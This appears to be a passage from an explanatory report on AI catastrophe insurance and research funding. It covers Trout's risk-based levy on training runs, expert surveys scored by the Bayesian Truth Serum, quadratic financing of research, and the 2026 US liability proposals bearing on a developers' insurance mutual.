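If the only aim is to fund research, a levy would be more direct than insurance. Five developers could provide $40 million by paying $8 million each, a twentieth of the assumed premium. The premium also pays for compensation and inspections, but a levy could fund research before an insurer exists.

Trout's 2024 paper on uninsurable risks describes a levy that developers would pay the government for each large training run, based on how much harm the run might do. A government agency would estimate the harm from various disasters in dollars, and experts would estimate their chances in a regular survey. If the experts thought a training run had a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster, for example, the levy would be $100 million.

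The survey would include people at the developers, who know the most but would gain from giving low estimates. Trout would reward answers that are more common than the respondents predicted, a method called the Bayesian Truth Serum. In theory, respondents then do best by answering honestly, as long as most of the others do too. The government could also ignore a developer's own answers when setting that developer's fee.

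Some of the money would go to research through quadratic financing. Developers would contribute to the projects they liked, and the government would top up each one using this formula:

total funding = (√first contribution + √second contribution + …)²

If one developer gives $4 million to a project, the total is $4 million and the government adds nothing. If four developers give $1 million each, the total is (1 + 1 + 1 + 1)², or $16 million, so the government adds $12 million. The formula favours research that helps several developers, which each would underfund alone. But four companies can easily agree to support one another's favourite projects, and Trout acknowledges that safeguards against this would be needed.

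The main advantage of a levy is that it has no policy limit, so the government can charge for the risk of extinction even though it could never pay a claim. It still has to set the fee, and experts disagree enormously about that risk, so the fee could end up close to zero or high enough to stop development. A flat levy that paid for an agreed research budget would avoid that dispute, but it wouldn't reward developers for being careful.

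### Liability proposals in 2026

American politicians are considering AI liability rules, which would determine how much an AI insurer could lose. The Trump administration has embraced liability as a way to enforce AI safety, and Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, expects conflicts over who pays. Senate negotiators have drafted a bill that would give AI companies a duty of care and let the government block unsafe models, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. A House Democrat's draft would make it easier for victims to sue developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

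A duty of care is usually part of negligence law, so the Senate's approach could leave an insurer with a reason to keep standards low. The model bill in the Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) would avoid this by making frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophes. Strict liability would suit Trout's mutual better, but the institute, which campaigns for stricter AI regulation, argues that some failures would cause losses too large for any insurer to cover.

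California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on transparency, safety plans and incident reports, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The reports would give a mutual incidents to study before it had any claims. But the Senate draft would override state AI laws, so the mutual might have to collect that information itself.

A mutual has gained some support within the industry. Trout and colleagues included one in their July 2026 proposals for insuring AI agents. The co-authors include researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the most obvious potential members, though they don't speak for their employers. Trout and colleagues call their discussion of catastrophes preliminary and leave the design of the mutual's finances, including who would provide the capital, to future work.
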